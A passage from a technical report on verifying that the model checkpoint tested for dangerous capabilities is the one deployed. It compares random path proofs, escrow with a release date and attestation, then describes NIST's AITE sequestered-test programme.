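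These results show resistance only to the attacks tried, which is much weaker than a proof that no attack works. If a developer falsifies a single neuron in a layer of 4,096, a random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of going through it, so the evaluator would need about 12,300 paths for a 95% chance of finding it. Anchuri and colleagues leave open how to protect language models against a developer who can falsify the computation in any way. The evaluator also has to allow small mismatches because of rounding, and a model very similar to the committed one might stay within that margin.

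The random path method also requires the developer to reveal some of the weights. One path exposes a tiny fraction of a model, but thousands of paths would expose much more, and a developer with a proprietary model may refuse. Anchuri and colleagues discuss adding zero knowledge as future work.

Finally, they assume that somebody computed the commitment to the weights correctly at the end of training. If a developer commits to the wrong checkpoint, its proofs for that checkpoint will still pass. This matters a lot to anyone who wants to know how the developer trained those weights, but little to an evaluator who only wants to know that the test and the public service use the same weights, as long as the proofs for both refer to the same commitment. Balan and colleagues found in 2025 that nobody had yet linked proofs for training, testing and use into a complete chain.

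### Escrow with a release date

In an escrow arrangement, the developer gives a copy of the checkpoint to an independent custodian, who hashes it and confirms that the digest matches the published commitment. The custodian releases the copy on a date the parties set in advance, or when an agreed condition is met, such as public models becoming more capable than the checkpoint in every area of risk the developer tracks. Anyone can then download the checkpoint, hash it and repeat the test.

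Repeating a test is convincing only if the evaluator kept the full answers from the original run. Two different checkpoints can both score 81%, but they are very unlikely to give the same 500 long answers word for word, so a match is strong evidence that the committed checkpoint was the one tested. To make the answers reproducible, the deposit must include the software, the settings and the random seeds, and the software must add numbers in a fixed order so that rounding does not change the answers.

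This evidence can come too late to prevent harm. If a developer releases a dangerous model in 2027 and the custodian publishes the weights in 2030, the public will learn of a swap three years after the model's release. The prospect of exposure may still deter a developer that expects to be in business by then. Publishing the weights early would deter more, but it would also give everyone access to a possibly hazardous model.

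Before the release, the custodian can send the same questions to its genuine copy of the model and to the public service, then compare the answers using the statistical tests that Cai and colleagues studied. Outside auditors of a proprietary model lack such a copy. If the developer disputes an answer, another method from Anchuri and colleagues could settle the dispute. It compares the two parties' computations, narrows their disagreement to a single step, and requires only one party to be honest.

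A custodian who also ran the original test would be what Bucknall and colleagues call a trusted intermediary, a neutral party that sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. They note that this requires no new technology, but developers may be unwilling to give up control. The custodian would also be an attractive target for thieves. No frontier developer appears to have made such a deposit with a fixed release date.

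### How the three compare

| Method | What it can link | Cost for a very large model | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation that covers the weights | The committed file, the test and the score | About 7% more running time in normal use, plus code review | Hardware makers, whoever verifies the attestation, authors of unseen code |
| Full cryptographic proof | The committed weights and each answer | Impractical so far | Nobody, if the cryptography is sound |
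| Random path proof | The committed weights and each answer, unless the substitute is very similar | Low for 7 billion weights, not yet shown for frontier models | Nobody, but an unknown forgery might pass |
| Escrow | The committed file and the recorded answers, after release | Secure storage for years | The custodian, until release |

Attestation is the most practical of these methods for a dangerous-capability test before a model's release. It produces a result immediately, and it can hide the weights from the evaluator and the questions from the developer. Proofs of inference do not hide the questions, because the developer has to run the model on them. Bucknall and colleagues note that existing proposals for audits with zero-knowledge proofs assume that the developer can see the whole audit.

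Escrow would complement attestation well. If somebody discovers in 2029 that the chips used in a 2027 test were insecure, the attestation loses much of its value, but the custodian can still rerun the test on the deposited checkpoint. Neither method shows what customers are using unless somebody also checks the public service, as the second enclave in the Cambridge prototype does.

### NIST's sequestered tests

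NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme launched in July 2026, relies on institutional custody. Owners of unpublished data give NIST a dataset and a task, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the tests. In its road map, NIST (2026) describes itself as a neutral third party that keeps the test data out of the models' training data. According to *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, NIST protects the data and models it receives as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that is not secret.

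This is much simpler than an enclave, and a developer never has to see the questions, though both sides have to trust NIST's staff and computers. That may be acceptable for the first three tasks, which concern quantum devices, genomics and events in videos, but developers may hesitate to hand over the weights of a frontier model. The programme is also very new. It started with results from a single model, and NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has also agreed to work with OpenMined, using PySyft, on tests that keep data and models confidential by technical means.

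AITE protects the test better than it identifies the model. NIST plans to identify each model in its results by name, but a name does not specify a checkpoint. If a developer submits the model's files, NIST could hash them and print the SHA-256 digest next to the score. Anyone who later obtained the files could check whether they had the model NIST tested.
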